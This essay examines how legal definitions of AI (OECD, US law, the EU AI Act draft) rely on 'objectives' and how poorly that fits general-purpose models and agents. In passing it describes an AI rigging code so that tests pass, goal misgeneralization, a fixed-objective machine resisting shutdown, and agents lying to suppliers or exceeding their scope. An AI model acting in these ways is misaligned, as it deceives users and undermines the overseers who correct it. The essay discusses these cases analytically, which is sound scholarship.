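# Legal definitions of AI that refer to objectives, and how they fit general-purpose models and agents

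## What a legal definition of AI does, and what "objective" can mean

Many laws that regulate artificial intelligence (AI) set their scope by defining an "AI system". A common definition is a machine that takes in data and, for some set of objectives, produces outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, adopted a version of this definition in 2019, and lawmakers elsewhere copied or adapted the wording. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents and traces most official definitions to the OECD and, before that, to a university textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. The textbook is built around the idea of an agent, which is something that perceives its surroundings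 and acts on them, typically to reach a goal.

A chess program fits that picture well. The fit is less obvious for a general-purpose AI model, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and whose makers don't choose a single task for it in advance. It is also less obvious for an AI agent in the newer, commercial sense of a system that plans and takes a series of actions, often with software tools, under limited human direction. Whether the formula works for these systems depends a good deal on what "objective" means, and the laws rarely define the word.

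### Two jobs for a definition

A definition in a statute is an instruction about how to read the rest of the text, which *Definitions in law across legal cultures and jurisdictions*, a handbook entry, calls an "interpretation directive". Its most visible function is to settle what the law covers. One clause applies the law to AI systems and another defines "AI system". Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, keeps the two clauses apart because the first can work only as well as the definition in the second. The other function is to supply terms for later rules. A law may put one duty on the company that provides a system and a different duty on the company that uses it, or make a duty depend on the system's purpose, and those terms need definitions too.

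The two jobs can go wrong in different ways, as an example without AI shows. The *Commonwealth Legislative Drafting Manual* contains a model definition of "theatre" that includes cinemas and concert halls. Suppose a fire-safety law applies to theatres, but the drafter forgets to include that definition. A cinema owner can then argue that the law does not apply. Now suppose the drafter includes it, but the law requires one exit for every hundred people of "capacity" and defines capacity as the number of fixed seats. The law then covers a concert hall where the audience stands, but requires almost no exits there. Rewriting the definition of "theatre" would not fix this, because the problem is in the definition of "capacity".

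Both failures have counterparts in AI. Schuett calls a definition under-inclusive when it misses cases that need regulation, and points out that a test based on achieving goals would leave out a self-driving car that cannot reliably identify pedestrians. The same test is also over-inclusive, since it covers programs that play games. Sun and colleagues give an example of the wrong-duties failure. In 2023, the Italian data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over the personal data used to train the underlying model. OpenAI restored the service after adding disclosures, but these applied to the service, and the data may already have been embedded in the model. The law covered ChatGPT, but the remedy may have applied to the wrong part of the product. Because the case arose under data protection law, it is only an analogy for an AI statute.

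Whether something counts as AI under a law is therefore a separate question from what the law then requires of its makers and users. The OECD also separates the two. Its explainer *What is AI?* describes the OECD definition as covering systems from simple to complex and leaves individual jurisdictions to add narrower criteria for particular contexts. The drafting rules in the Pennsylvania Code support the same separation by warning against putting substantive provisions inside a definition. They also recommend defining any word that has several dictionary meanings, and "objective" has at least five possible meanings when a general-purpose model is involved. Following such a model from the data centre to the customer helps show where these meanings come from.

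### How a general-purpose model is made and put to work

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a fixed structure that turns text into a prediction of what comes next. The parameters are useless at first. In pre-training, the developer runs vast amounts of text through the model, and at each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, every token, which may be a piece of a word). The training software then computes a penalty, usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that actually follows. The penalty is about 0.7 if that probability was one half and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. The software adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the average penalty, then repeats the process. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent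 experts, pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

Next-word training produces a base model, which is good at continuing text but not yet much of an assistant. Further training makes it a better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the developer rewards outputs that match people's preferences and penalises those that do not. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the reward depends on something a computer can check, such as whether a sum is right or a program runs. These methods therefore optimise a reward instead of the next-word penalty, and a finished model has usually been trained to optimise several different quantities in turn.

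A company then buys access to the model and builds it into a product, such as an airline's customer-service assistant. The company writes standing instructions, called a system prompt, which accompany every conversation and which the customer may never see. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, calls such a company an operator. OpenAI calls it a "developer", which is confusing because that is also the natural word for the firm that trained the model. The user's prompt follows the operator's instructions, and the model produces its reply one token at a time.

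An agent also needs a way to use tools. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's counterpart to the Anthropic document, describes how this works. The instructions list the available tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code, and the model can address a message to one of them. The surrounding software runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation, and runs the model again on the longer text. This repeats until the model produces a message that ends the turn. The model typically decides which tool to use and when. Some tool calls, such as those that send an e-mail or delete a file, are hard to reverse.

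The distinction between a model and a system matters in law because duties can attach to either. Sun and colleagues propose that a model consists of the trained parameters and their architecture, and that a system consists of one or more models plus an interface and the configuration that connects the parts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system. Under the proposed definitions, the system prompt is outside the model, because an operator can rewrite it without changing any parameters. Agents always count as systems. Companies use the terms less consistently. OpenAI published a "model card" for GPT-3 and has called the equivalent document a "system card" since GPT-4, while Google DeepMind's "model card" for Gemini 3 Pro also covers safety filters that belong to the product around the model.

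### Five things "objective" could name

The most exact candidate for the meaning of "objective" is the training objective, the mathematical quantity that training makes the model minimise or maximise. The OECD uses the word in this sense when it describes language models as having the objective to "predict the next word". But the training objective describes how a model came about. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), an early theoretical paper on the subject, points out that once training is over, the model's output no longer depends directly on this objective. The model computes it using the parameters that training produced.

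A second candidate is the developer's aim, meaning what the company wanted when it built the system. OpenAI wants models that are useful, safe and aligned with the needs of users and developers, and acknowledges that its goals can conflict. Askell and colleagues describe Claude as central to Anthropic's commercial success as well as to its mission. Such aims exist in people's minds and in company documents, so a court could look for evidence of them, but for a general-purpose product they are so broad that they hardly distinguish one use from another.

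"Objective" might instead mean the instruction that an operator or user gives, which is probably closest to ordinary speech. Instructions change between conversations, and several can apply at once, which is why OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a ranking by authority: if a recipe app's operator confines the assistant to cookery and a user asks for the sports news, the operator's instruction should prevail. Askell and colleagues distinguish what a person asks for from the person's final goal, using the example of a user who wants code edited "so the tests don't fail". A model could satisfy those words by rigging the code to pass the tests, leaving the user with a broken program. A legal reading of "objective" as instruction would have to choose between the words and the final goal, or cover both.

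An agent also sets itself intermediate goals. Someone who asks an agent to arrange a business trip to London has not asked it to search for hotels near Canary Wharf below a certain price, but the agent has to take some such step. OpenAI's rules call for an agreed scope that specifies, among other things, which sub-goals the assistant may pursue. The OECD also accepts that some systems develop their own sub-objectives and sometimes set objectives for other systems, although it holds that people are always at the origin of the process. Systems already set objectives for one another in ordinary use. When one copy of Claude directs several others, Askell and colleagues treat the directing copy as the operator or user of the rest. One system's intermediate goal thus becomes an instruction to another system that no person wrote.

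Finally, "objective" could mean the goal that the trained model actually pursues, whatever anyone intended. A rule in OpenAI's document headed "No other objectives" bars the assistant from adopting goals beyond those its instructions entail, but OpenAI concedes in the same document that its production models do not yet fully reflect its rules. Askell and colleagues make a similar concession about Claude. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) gives one reason why a model may not pursue the goal its developers intended: the feedback in training can be entirely correct and still be consistent with several different goals. If every answer that earned a reward was both true and agreeable, a model could have learned to produce truth or agreeableness, and the difference would show only when an answer could not be both. Researchers disagree about how far it makes sense to credit a language model with goals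 at all. This meaning is difficult to use in a legal definition because it is the hardest of the five to establish from the outside, yet it is arguably the one that matters most when a system does harm.

Only some of the meanings of "objective" in this list apply to a model that is not yet part of a system. A model that someone has downloaded but not yet run was trained on an objective, and its developer has aims. It has no instruction or intermediate goals until somebody builds a system around it and gives it a task.

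### Three test cases

One older system and two recent ones show how much the answer varies. The first is a spam filter trained on messages that people have marked as junk or genuine. The second is a general chat assistant that a manager uses one afternoon to rank job applicants. The third is an agent whose owner has given it a bank account, an email address and the instruction to run a small shop at a profit.

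| Sense of "objective" | Spam filter | Chat assistant ranking applicants | Shop agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training objective | Clear, and close to the task | Clear as mathematics, but not about hiring | Clear as mathematics, but not about shops |
| Developer's aim | Clear: keep junk out of the inbox | Broad; may never have included hiring | Broad; may never have included shops |
| Operator's or user's instruction | Hardly any; the design fixes the task | Clear request, unclear criteria | Clear target, unclear limits |
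| Intermediate goals | None | Few, and easy to miss | Many, and unclear in advance |
| Goal in fact pursued | Little to dispute | Unclear | Unclear |

For the spam filter, the different meanings of "objective" almost coincide. The OECD lists simple classifiers among the systems whose developers encode the objective directly. A small gap remains between the training formula and what the inbox's owner wants, because a formula that counts all errors equally gives a lost job offer the same weight as a stray advertisement, while the owner would consider the lost offer worse. The developer can close this gap by changing the weights in the formula. If the filter turns out to block every message from one country, it is natural to say that it learned a bad rule, and describing that rule as a rival goal adds nothing to the explanation.

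In the hiring case, the manager pastes in forty CVs and asks for the best ten. The request makes the output clear but doesn't define "best". The manager may want the most skilled applicants or ones who will stay for five years, and the assistant has to choose a criterion. If it works through intermediate steps before answering, as many recent models do, it may settle on one that nobody asked for, such as marking down gaps in employment. The goal it pursues is even harder to identify, because the same plausible list could come from selecting for ability, selecting for resemblance to CVs that the training text praised, or producing whatever the manager will find convincing. This use also didn't exist until the manager typed the request, and an hour earlier the same assistant, with the same parameters, may have been writing a birthday poem.

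The shop agent's instruction is the clearest of the three in that an accountant can measure profit to the penny, but it doesn't specify over what period, or whether the agent may sell the refrigerator. OpenAI gives the example of an assistant that misunderstands "clean up my desktop" and deletes every file on it, and an agent running a shop has many more ways to make that kind of mistake. Most of what it does will serve goals that its owner never stated and may never see, such as finding a cheaper supplier, raising the price of umbrellas when it rains, or putting off a customer who wants a refund. Its behavior also won't usually show which goal it really pursues, because an agent that aims at profit and one that aims at a healthy figure in the ledger will act alike in most weeks. OpenAI's rules forbid an assistant to accumulate resources as an end in itself and allow it only as a means of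 carrying out instructions. Accumulating money and stock is most of a shopkeeper's job, so the owner might not notice if the agent broke that rule.

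## From the textbook agent to the first legal definitions, 2018 to 2020

Lawmakers took the word "objective" from computer science, which had applied it to machines much simpler than an agent that runs a shop. Between 2018 and 2020, four official texts drew, directly or through another source, on Russell and Norvig's textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. They were a US defence act, a definition by experts advising the European Commission, the OECD's recommendation on AI and a US statute on national AI policy.

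### The agent in the textbook

Russell and Norvig begin by sorting earlier definitions of AI by whether they concern thinking or behaviour, and by whether they measure a machine against people or against an ideal standard called rationality. Rationality means doing the right thing given what one knows. They build their book on rational behaviour, so they never have to settle whether a machine thinks or how closely it resembles a person.

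Their agent receives information ("percepts") through sensors and acts on its surroundings through actuators. An agent function, f: P* → A, maps every possible sequence of percepts to an action, where P* is the set of all percept sequences and A is the set of actions. An agent program is the software that carries out this function on a physical machine. Judging the agent also requires a performance measure, which scores the states of the world that the agent brings about. A rational agent chooses the action with the highest expected score, given its percepts so far and any knowledge its designer built in.

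The textbook's running example is a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares. It cleans the square it is on if that square is dirty and otherwise moves to the other one. This rule works well if the performance measure is one point for each clean square at each moment. But if the measure is the amount of dirt collected, a rational machine would do better to empty its bag onto the floor and collect the dirt again.

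The rule contains no goal. Russell and Norvig call this kind of machine a simple reflex agent, and they reserve the term "goal-based" for agents that hold a description of the situation they are meant to reach and use it to choose actions. In the textbook, then, an agent doesn't need a goal inside it, but it does need a performance measure, which belongs to whoever designs or judges the agent. The legal texts use a single word, either "goal" or "objective", for both the internal goal and the performance measure.

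*Agents Situated in Environments*, part of another AI textbook, gives a similar general picture. It lists goals or preferences among the things an agent's actions depend on, along with its knowledge, experience and abilities.

### Congress lists five kinds of AI

The first of the four texts borrowed from the textbook without committing itself to the goal-seeking agent. Cavello, Garcia and Tursman (2026), in *Defining Technologies of our Time*, a handbook of legal definitions that they edited, trace the first legal definition of AI in Congress to the John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2019, which became law in August 2018. Under section 238(g) of the act, "artificial intelligence" includes:

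1. systems that carry out tasks in changing and unpredictable conditions without much human oversight, or that learn from experience and improve with data;
2. systems that solve tasks calling for human-like abilities, such as perception, planning or communication;
3. systems designed to think or act like a human, with neural networks as one example;
4. sets of techniques, such as machine learning, for approximating a cognitive task;
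5. systems designed to act rationally, such as a software agent or robot that "achieves goals" by perceiving, planning, reasoning and acting.

Only the last item defines AI in terms of achieving goals. In his entry in the handbook, Mark Dalton traces it to Russell and Norvig's rational agent. The third item also matches their book, which opens by distinguishing four approaches to AI, including thinking like a human and acting like a human. Congress avoided choosing between the approaches by listing the items as alternatives, and the word "includes" leaves room for systems that fit none of them.

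A language model meets Congress's definition in several ways, because it has learned from data, it is a neural network, and machine learning produced it. None of these criteria requires identifying the model's objective. Dalton is less sure that the later generation of models fits comfortably, because the definition predates it, but on the wording alone the definition is too broad. As Cavello and colleagues point out in their handbook entry, approximating "a cognitive task" could describe basic statistical models and ordinary rule-based software, and Congress gave no threshold for how much human oversight is "significant".

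That breadth did limited harm in the section Congress wrote it for. The section supported the appointment of a senior official to coordinate AI work across the Department of Defense, and the definition helped the department track its spending. An over-inclusive definition used this way may bring ordinary software into a budget report, or tempt somebody to relabel that software as AI to win funds. Dalton objects more strongly that other drafters later used the text as a template for regulation, which needs more precision.

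### A goal in place of intelligence

In April 2018, the European Commission described AI as systems that "display intelligent behaviour" by analysing their environment and acting, with some autonomy, "to achieve specific goals". Its High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence rewrote this definition in *A definition of AI* (2018). The group removed "intelligent", arguing that intelligence is a vague concept in both machines and humans. Citing Russell and Norvig, it wrote that AI researchers mostly use rationality instead, meaning the ability to choose the best action for achieving a certain goal with the resources available.

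This substitution largely explains why goals appear in legal definitions. A drafter who stops comparing machines with people needs another way to describe what the machine does well, and success at a goal is the obvious choice. It can apply to both a chess program and a warehouse robot, and it doesn't require anyone to decide whether either understands anything.

The group illustrated its account with another cleaning machine. A camera photographs the floor, and a reasoning module decides whether the picture shows dirt and, if so, starts a vacuum cleaner. The resulting definition covers systems "designed by humans that, given a complex goal," perceive their environment, interpret data, reason about it and decide on the best action. The group did not explain "complex". It probably meant the word to exclude devices such as thermostats, but it is hard to see why cleaning a dirty floor is a complex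 goal if keeping a room at 20 degrees is not.

The word "given" was more deliberate. In a paragraph on goal-directed AI, the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence stated that humans specify the goals of current systems, which do not define their own, although some have more freedom to choose how to reach them. The group listed a machine's ability to define its own purpose among the open challenges on the way to general AI, meaning a system that can perform most human activities. It classed every system then in use as narrow.

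The group's final version, published in April 2019, kept "given a complex goal" but dropped the December draft's wording that the system decided "according to pre-defined parameters". It also added that a system may use symbolic rules or learn a numeric model, which made the definition more clearly neutral about technique. According to a course by the Learning Lab of Inria, the French computer science institute, later Commission work commonly refers to this version.

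### How the OECD turned the agent into a definition

The OECD was working on the same problem at almost the same time. In May 2018 its digital policy committee agreed to form an expert group, which grew to more than 50 members from government, industry, trade unions, civil society and universities. The group met four times between September 2018 and February 2019, and in November 2018 a subgroup began to write a description of an AI system. According to the OECD's 2019 book *Artificial Intelligence in Society*, the description was based on Russell and Norvig and was supposed to be understandable, technically accurate, technology-neutral and suitable for short and long time horizons.

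In the expert group's version, an AI system has sensors, "operational logic" and actuators. The operational logic takes data from the sensors and, for a given set of objectives, produces predictions, recommendations or decisions for the actuators. Sun and colleagues compared the OECD group's diagram and vocabulary with the textbook's. They found that "AI system" and "agent" had almost identical definitions, and that the group gave "intelligent agent" as another name for an AI system. "Operational logic", a term they rarely found elsewhere, was nearly the same as the agent function.

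Russell and Norvig separate the abstract function from the program that runs on a physical computer, while the OECD group's three-part system includes no computer. The textbook gives only some agents a model of the world, but the OECD group made a model the core of every AI system. Sun and colleagues criticise this choice mainly because it later blurred the line between a model and a system. A goal given to the machine, which only some textbook agents have, arguably also came to look like a standard part of all AI.

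The OECD group also allowed sensors and actuators to be human. A program that calculates a credit score doesn't itself grant or refuse a loan, so it has an actuator only if the bank's staff count as one. As Sun and colleagues observe, counting them makes the credit-scoring system a hybrid of software and bank employees, which is probably not how most people would picture it.

The OECD's member governments adopted the final text of the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* on 22 May 2019. Under its definition, an AI system is machine-based and can make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments, and it does so "for a given set of human-defined objectives". The definition adds that such systems operate with varying levels of autonomy.

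Most of these phrases describe parts of the agent. The operational logic passes the three kinds of output to the actuators, and the actuators influence an environment. Because the definition concerns outputs and effects, it applies to a hand-written rule as well as to a neural network. The phrase about autonomy means that the definition covers both software that only advises a loan officer and a car that drives itself.

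"Human-defined" was added later. The expert group's own wording, which Sun and colleagues reproduce, refers only to "a given set of Objectives". The added word suits a document that promotes a "human-centric" approach, because it attributes the machine's objectives to a person. In the handbook by Cavello and colleagues, Nathan Walker calls the emphasis ideal for stressing human responsibility but thinks it fits newer agents badly.

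But the word was not needed to hold people responsible. Under a separate principle in the Recommendation, "AI actors" should be accountable for the proper functioning of AI systems, according to their roles and the context. The OECD defines AI actors as those who play an active part in a system's lifecycle, including anyone who deploys or operates it. A company that operates a system is therefore covered whether its staff chose the objective, a customer typed it or the system arrived at it by itself. Putting responsibility into the definition as well created a risk that a system with an unclear objective would fall outside all the principles, including the one on accountability.

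### The wording enters American law and a technical standard

Congress copied the OECD wording into the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on 1 January 2021. The definition is now section 9401(3) of title 15, in the U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* chapter (2024). It omits the OECD's sentence on autonomy and adds that AI systems use machine and human inputs to do three things:

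- perceive real and virtual environments;
- turn those perceptions into models "through analysis in an automated manner";
- use the models to "formulate options for information or action".

The steps come from the OECD's book, but Congress condensed them. The OECD wrote "and/or" where Congress wrote "and", and it allowed people to build the model manually. Read literally, the American version may exclude a program that perceives only a virtual game board, or an old-fashioned expert system whose rules a person typed in. Those exclusions were probably unintended. The steps also fit a language model imperfectly. Training turns a large body of text into a model, but when a user types a prompt, the finished model processes it without building a new one. The sequence works if "perceive" and "abstract" describe the system's development and only the last step describes its use.

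The act had a wider purpose than section 238(g), coordinating civilian agencies as well as defence. Walker describes its definition as an attempt to reconcile the fragmented definitions used across government. He thinks Congress was right to drop phrases that likened machines to humans and to avoid naming particular techniques. Later federal texts have continued to rely on both the act's definition and the one in section 238(g).

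In July 2022, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 22989, a standard on AI terminology. It defines an AI system as an "engineered system" that generates outputs "for a given set of human-defined objectives". Its examples of outputs include content as well as forecasts, recommendations and decisions, so it covers generated text and images more directly than earlier definitions did, but it keeps their wording about objectives.

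| Text | Words about goals | Comparison with people | Techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 238(g), August 2018 | One alternative of five: an agent or robot that "achieves goals" | Yes | Names machine learning and neural networks, among others |
| High-Level Expert Group, April 2019 | "given a complex goal" | No | Allows symbolic rules or a learned numeric model |
| OECD, May 2019 | "for a given set of human-defined objectives" | No | None named |
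| 15 U.S.C. 9401(3), January 2021 | Same as the OECD | No | None named, but three processing steps |
| ISO/IEC 22989, July 2022 | Same as the OECD | No | None named |

### Why the picture suited the systems of 2019

The agent picture worked because the best-known systems of the time had tasks that could be stated in a phrase. In the OECD's book, a credit-scoring system assesses creditworthiness, an assistant for visually impaired people helps them travel from one place to another, DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero proposes moves in the board game Go, and a self-driving car has to get from A to B safely and as quickly as possible. Recommendation systems also fitted the picture. The High-Level Expert Group gave them as a common use of reinforcement learning, where the reward serves as the goal.

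For each of these, a developer could write down a score, train or program the system to do well on it, and sell a product for roughly the same purpose. The different meanings of "objective" therefore referred to nearly the same thing, as they do for the spam filter but not for a chat assistant.

They were not identical even then. The OECD's book gives creditworthiness as the credit-scoring system's objective, while its shorter web page, *How artificial intelligence works*, gives approving or denying a loan. The software estimates creditworthiness, and the bank uses the estimate to approve or deny the loan. The difference could matter a great deal to an applicant whom the software rates accurately and the bank still rejects. In the driving example, safety and speed conflict, and somebody has to decide how much of one to give up for the other. Drafters did not have to resolve these points,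 because any objective a lawyer chose was human-defined, so the definition covered the system.

The OECD's book called narrow AI the current state of the art and gave AlphaGo as an example of the most advanced systems available. It set aside artificial general intelligence as hypothetical and longer-term. That was a fair description of the market, but in February 2019, the same month the expert group approved its diagrams, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could attempt translation and summaries without separate training for either. By the time Congress enacted the OECD wording, developers had been building products for several months on GPT-3, the first commercial general-purpose language model.

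### Two readings of "human-defined objectives"

The spam filter meets every part of the 2019 OECD definition. It is machine-based, its developer gave it the objective of separating junk from genuine mail, and its predictions influence a virtual environment by moving messages from one folder to another. Whether the chat assistant and the shop agent meet the definition depends on what counts as "a given set of human-defined objectives".

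On a narrow reading, these words mean a fixed list of goals that people set before the system starts work. "Given" and "set" both suggest something already settled. The OECD placed articulating a system's objectives in the planning and design phase, before anyone collects data. Lawyers also often argue that every word in a statute should have some effect, and "human-defined" would exclude hardly anything if it covered every goal that can be traced back to a person.

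The chat assistant is a doubtful case on this reading, because its developer never listed ranking job applicants among its goals. The manager supplied that goal when the product was already in use. The developer's training objective could be counted instead, but it would be strange to describe a shortlist of ten applicants as a recommendation made for the objective of predicting the next word. The shop agent fits slightly better, since its owner set the profit target before it began. But if it instructs a second agent to haggle with suppliers, no person has defined that objective or even knows about it, so the second agent might fall outside the definition while doing much the same work as the first.

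On a generous reading, a prompt is itself a human-defined objective. The manager is human and defined what the assistant was to do, and the text does not require the objective to come from the developer or to be set in advance. Because the OECD's definition covers a system that *can* make recommendations for a given set of objectives, the assistant qualifies even before the manager opens it. The haggling agent also qualifies if a chain of instructions leading back to the shop's owner is enough, as the OECD's later view that people are always at the origin suggests.

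It is uncertain how long such a chain can be. In the handbook by Cavello and colleagues, Christine Custis gives the example of Anthropic's "constitutional AI", in which one AI model helps train another under principles that people wrote. She suggests that principles are at least one level more abstract than objectives, and sees this as a sign that objectives may no longer always be human-defined. A supporter of the generous reading would reply that people wrote the principles. Walker would amend the American statute to cover "direct or indirect" human-defined objectives, which would in effect write the generous reading into the law.

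The generous reading is better for deciding what counts as AI. It fits the word "can", and it avoids the odd result that a system falls outside an AI law because it has too many uses. However, it means that "human-defined" adds almost nothing to the definition. That hardly matters in a non-binding recommendation, but in a statute a company's lawyers could argue over the phrase. Tracing the haggling agent back to the owner brings the agent within the definition, but doesn't determine whether the owner, the developer or anyone else had a duty to stop it from lying to a supplier.

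A broader reading of "objectives" solves one problem the 2019 wording has with generative systems, but the list of outputs causes another. A birthday poem is not obviously a prediction, recommendation or decision. This makes little difference for the chat assistant, because a system that can also rank applicants is covered even while it is writing poems. It is less clear whether the definition covers a program that only generates pictures. Walker argues that the American definition can cover generative AI because generation rests on predictive modelling, but he warns that readers could conclude the opposite because the word "generate" is missing.

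### Russell's objection to fixed objectives

Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the textbook, was by then arguing against the picture for a different reason. In *Human Compatible*, published a few months after the OECD adopted its Recommendation, he criticised what he called the standard model of AI, in which people give a machine a fixed objective and the machine pursues it as well as it can. He worried that people are bad at writing objectives. King Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and his food turned to gold too. A machine with a fixed objective has no reason to protect anything the objective leaves out, and it can do more damage the more capable it is. Such a machine may even have a reason to resist being switched off, since a robot told to fetch the coffee can't fetch it once it is off.

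Russell proposed building machines that aim to satisfy human preferences but start out uncertain what those preferences are and learn about them from what people do. When a person reaches for the off switch, such a machine has evidence that it was about to do something unwanted, and so has a reason to let the person press it. He and Norvig included the idea in the fourth edition of their textbook in 2020, where they no longer assume that an agent's objective is fixed and known to it. The OECD and the High-Level Expert Group had both worked from the third edition, published in 2009.

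Russell's argument is about how to design machines, so it doesn't show that lawmakers were wrong to describe machines by their objectives. But it does make the narrow reading of the OECD's words less attractive. A law limited to systems with a fixed list of human-defined goals would cover the kind of machine Russell considers dangerous, but might miss one built to his own proposal, because its designers would have deliberately left the objective partly open.

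## The EU's first draft meets general-purpose AI, 2021 to 2022

On 21 April 2021 the European Commission proposed the Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), which would put the OECD's wording into binding law in 27 countries. That wording could then help determine who had to test a product before selling it. The draft also relied on a second idea about goals, a product's "intended purpose", which the Commission took from EU product safety law.

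For the proposal to become law, the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, where ministers from the member states meet, had to agree on a text. Governments take turns holding the Council presidency for six months, and the one holding it drafts the compromises. Three consecutive presidencies tried to fit general-purpose systems into the draft.

### What the Commission proposed

The draft defined an AI system as software that uses at least one technique listed in Annex I and can generate outputs "for a given set of human-defined objectives". The Commission added "content" to the OECD's list of outputs, which made it clear that generated text, such as a birthday poem, counts as an output.

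Annex I had three headings: machine learning; logic- and knowledge-based methods, such as expert systems; and statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, and search and optimisation. A recital (an introductory paragraph that helps courts interpret a law), reproduced by the legislation tracker EU Monitor, calls for keeping the list up to date as technology changes. The European Commission would do this through delegated acts, which let it amend parts of a law without repeating the whole legislative process. The Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum* called the result a "single future-proof definition of AI".

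Meeting the definition brought few duties in itself. The draft banned a handful of practices, such as social scoring by public authorities, and required some systems to disclose that they were AI. Most of its rules applied only to high-risk systems. A system was high-risk if it was a safety component of a product, such as a machine, that already needed an outside inspection, or if its use appeared in Annex III, a list of sensitive uses. *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act* (Boine and Rolnick, 2023) lists 21 of these uses, including selecting job applicants, assessing students and scoring people's credit.

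Every item on the list describes a use, and under the draft the provider, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market, decided what its system was for. The draft defined intended purpose as the use the provider intends, as specified in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. A program sold for screening CVs therefore had all the high-risk duties, while a spam filter counted as AI but had none of them.

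### Where intended purpose comes from

European product law has long tied safety requirements to what a product is for. Boine and Rolnick give the example of geotextiles, synthetic fabrics that builders use to reinforce or drain soil. A manufacturer has to follow one technical standard if it sells the fabric for roads and another if it sells it for dams, even if the fabric is the same. A product's purpose can also matter in sales law. A French court cancelled the sale of a pony because it was two centimetres taller than advertised. The difference would not have mattered to most buyers, but the seller had sold it for competitions with a height limit.

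The approach suits a lift well. The manufacturer knows before designing it that the lift will carry people between floors. Engineers can therefore work out which failures matter, an inspector can choose a test load, and the manufacturer can print the maximum load on the wall. If a builder then uses the lift to hoist concrete blocks, the builder is fairly clearly at fault.

It also works for a blood test. EU rules on laboratory diagnostics define a device's performance by whether it achieves the purpose its manufacturer claims. The manufacturer has a reason to state that purpose carefully, because hospitals won't buy a test unless they're told what it detects, and every extra claim needs extra evidence.

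The draft AI Act used intended purpose in much the same way. Providers of high-risk systems had to test them against measures suited to the purpose, use training data that represented the people on whom the system would be used, and reach a level of accuracy appropriate to the purpose. Testing did not need to go beyond what was necessary to achieve that purpose. This limit is sensible for a CV-screening program, which does not need to be tested on unrelated tasks such as dispatching ambulances.

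Boine and Rolnick argue that the Commission was thinking of the systems that had caused scandals in the late 2010s. One was COMPAS, a statistical tool that American courts used to estimate how likely defendants were to reoffend, and which the news organisation ProPublica found to be biased against Black defendants. Such a tool has a single purpose, and the harm it does depends heavily on where people use it and on its data. The Commission's White Paper of February 2020 accordingly judged risk by sector and intended use. GPT-3 came out four months later, but the Commission kept its approach. Boine and Rolnick attribute this to path dependence, meaning that earlier decisions shaped the later one.

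They also see the word "software" in the 2021 definition as a sign that lawmakers had stopped thinking of AI as an agent. That seems only partly right. Lawmakers may have chosen the word because EU law on medical devices already regulated "software", and the clause on objectives still came from the OECD's diagram of an agent. The draft therefore regulated AI as a product with a purpose, even though it described AI in terms of an agent with objectives.

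### A teacher marks essays with a language model

Problems arise when a developer sells a model without saying what it is for. *Why The AI Act Fails to Understand Generative AI* (Boine and Rolnick, 2025) gives the example of a schoolteacher who decides to evaluate students with a language model. Lenhart, Adams and colleagues retell it in their commentary on the finished Act. The example applies to the 2021 draft as follows.

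1. The developer trains the model and offers it for writing, summarising and answering questions. Its documents mention no use on the Annex III list.
2. Without a listed purpose, the model isn't high-risk. The developer has no high-risk duties while it chooses the data and designs the training.
3. A teacher pastes in thirty essays and asks for marks. Assessing students is on the list, but the teacher is the only person who intends this use.
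4. If anyone now has to meet the high-risk requirements, it is the teacher or the school.

The Commission had written those requirements for a manufacturer. They include removing risks through design, checking that the training data are relevant and representative, and writing technical documentation before the system goes into use. The teacher has never seen the training data and can't change the design. As Boine and Rolnick write, the rules assume that the purpose is chosen before the system is built.

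Boine and Rolnick think the developer could not comply either, because it doesn't know which pupils the model will assess, or in which subject or language, and so can't say what data would be representative or what accuracy would be adequate. They add that a general-purpose system has too many possible uses to prepare for. This last point is weaker because the draft listed only 21 high-risk uses, and a developer could test one model on essay marking and CV screening without preparing it for everything. But the list is short only because its entries are broad, with "assessing students" covering both a spelling test for eight-year-olds and a final examination in medicine.

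They expected schools and other users to do one of three things: ignore the law, keep general-purpose systems out of sensitive work, or try to comply. Complying would mean getting access to the training data, documenting the model and probably training it further. Many of these users are local public bodies, such as schools and emergency services, and few of them could afford to do that.

A defender of the draft could reply that the definition doesn't require a purpose to be narrow. If a developer's advertisements recommended its model for marking essays, the developer would have stated a purpose on the high-risk list, and the high-risk duties would apply. This reading would have covered developers who marketed their models carelessly, but it would also have given developers a reason not to state a purpose. A blood test won't sell without a stated purpose, so its maker has to give one, but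 a chat assistant sells very well without one.

The draft went beyond stated purposes in one place, where it required providers to consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse". A provider could easily foresee people using a general-purpose model to mark essays. But the duty applied only to systems that were already high-risk, so it could not make a general-purpose model high-risk.

Intended purpose is even harder to apply to agents. An agent that runs a shop might decide to hire a Saturday assistant, advertise the job and rank the applicants. It would then be doing something on the high-risk list that neither its developer nor its owner intended. Even a rule based on the user's purpose instead of the provider's might miss this case.

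### Three attempts at a repair

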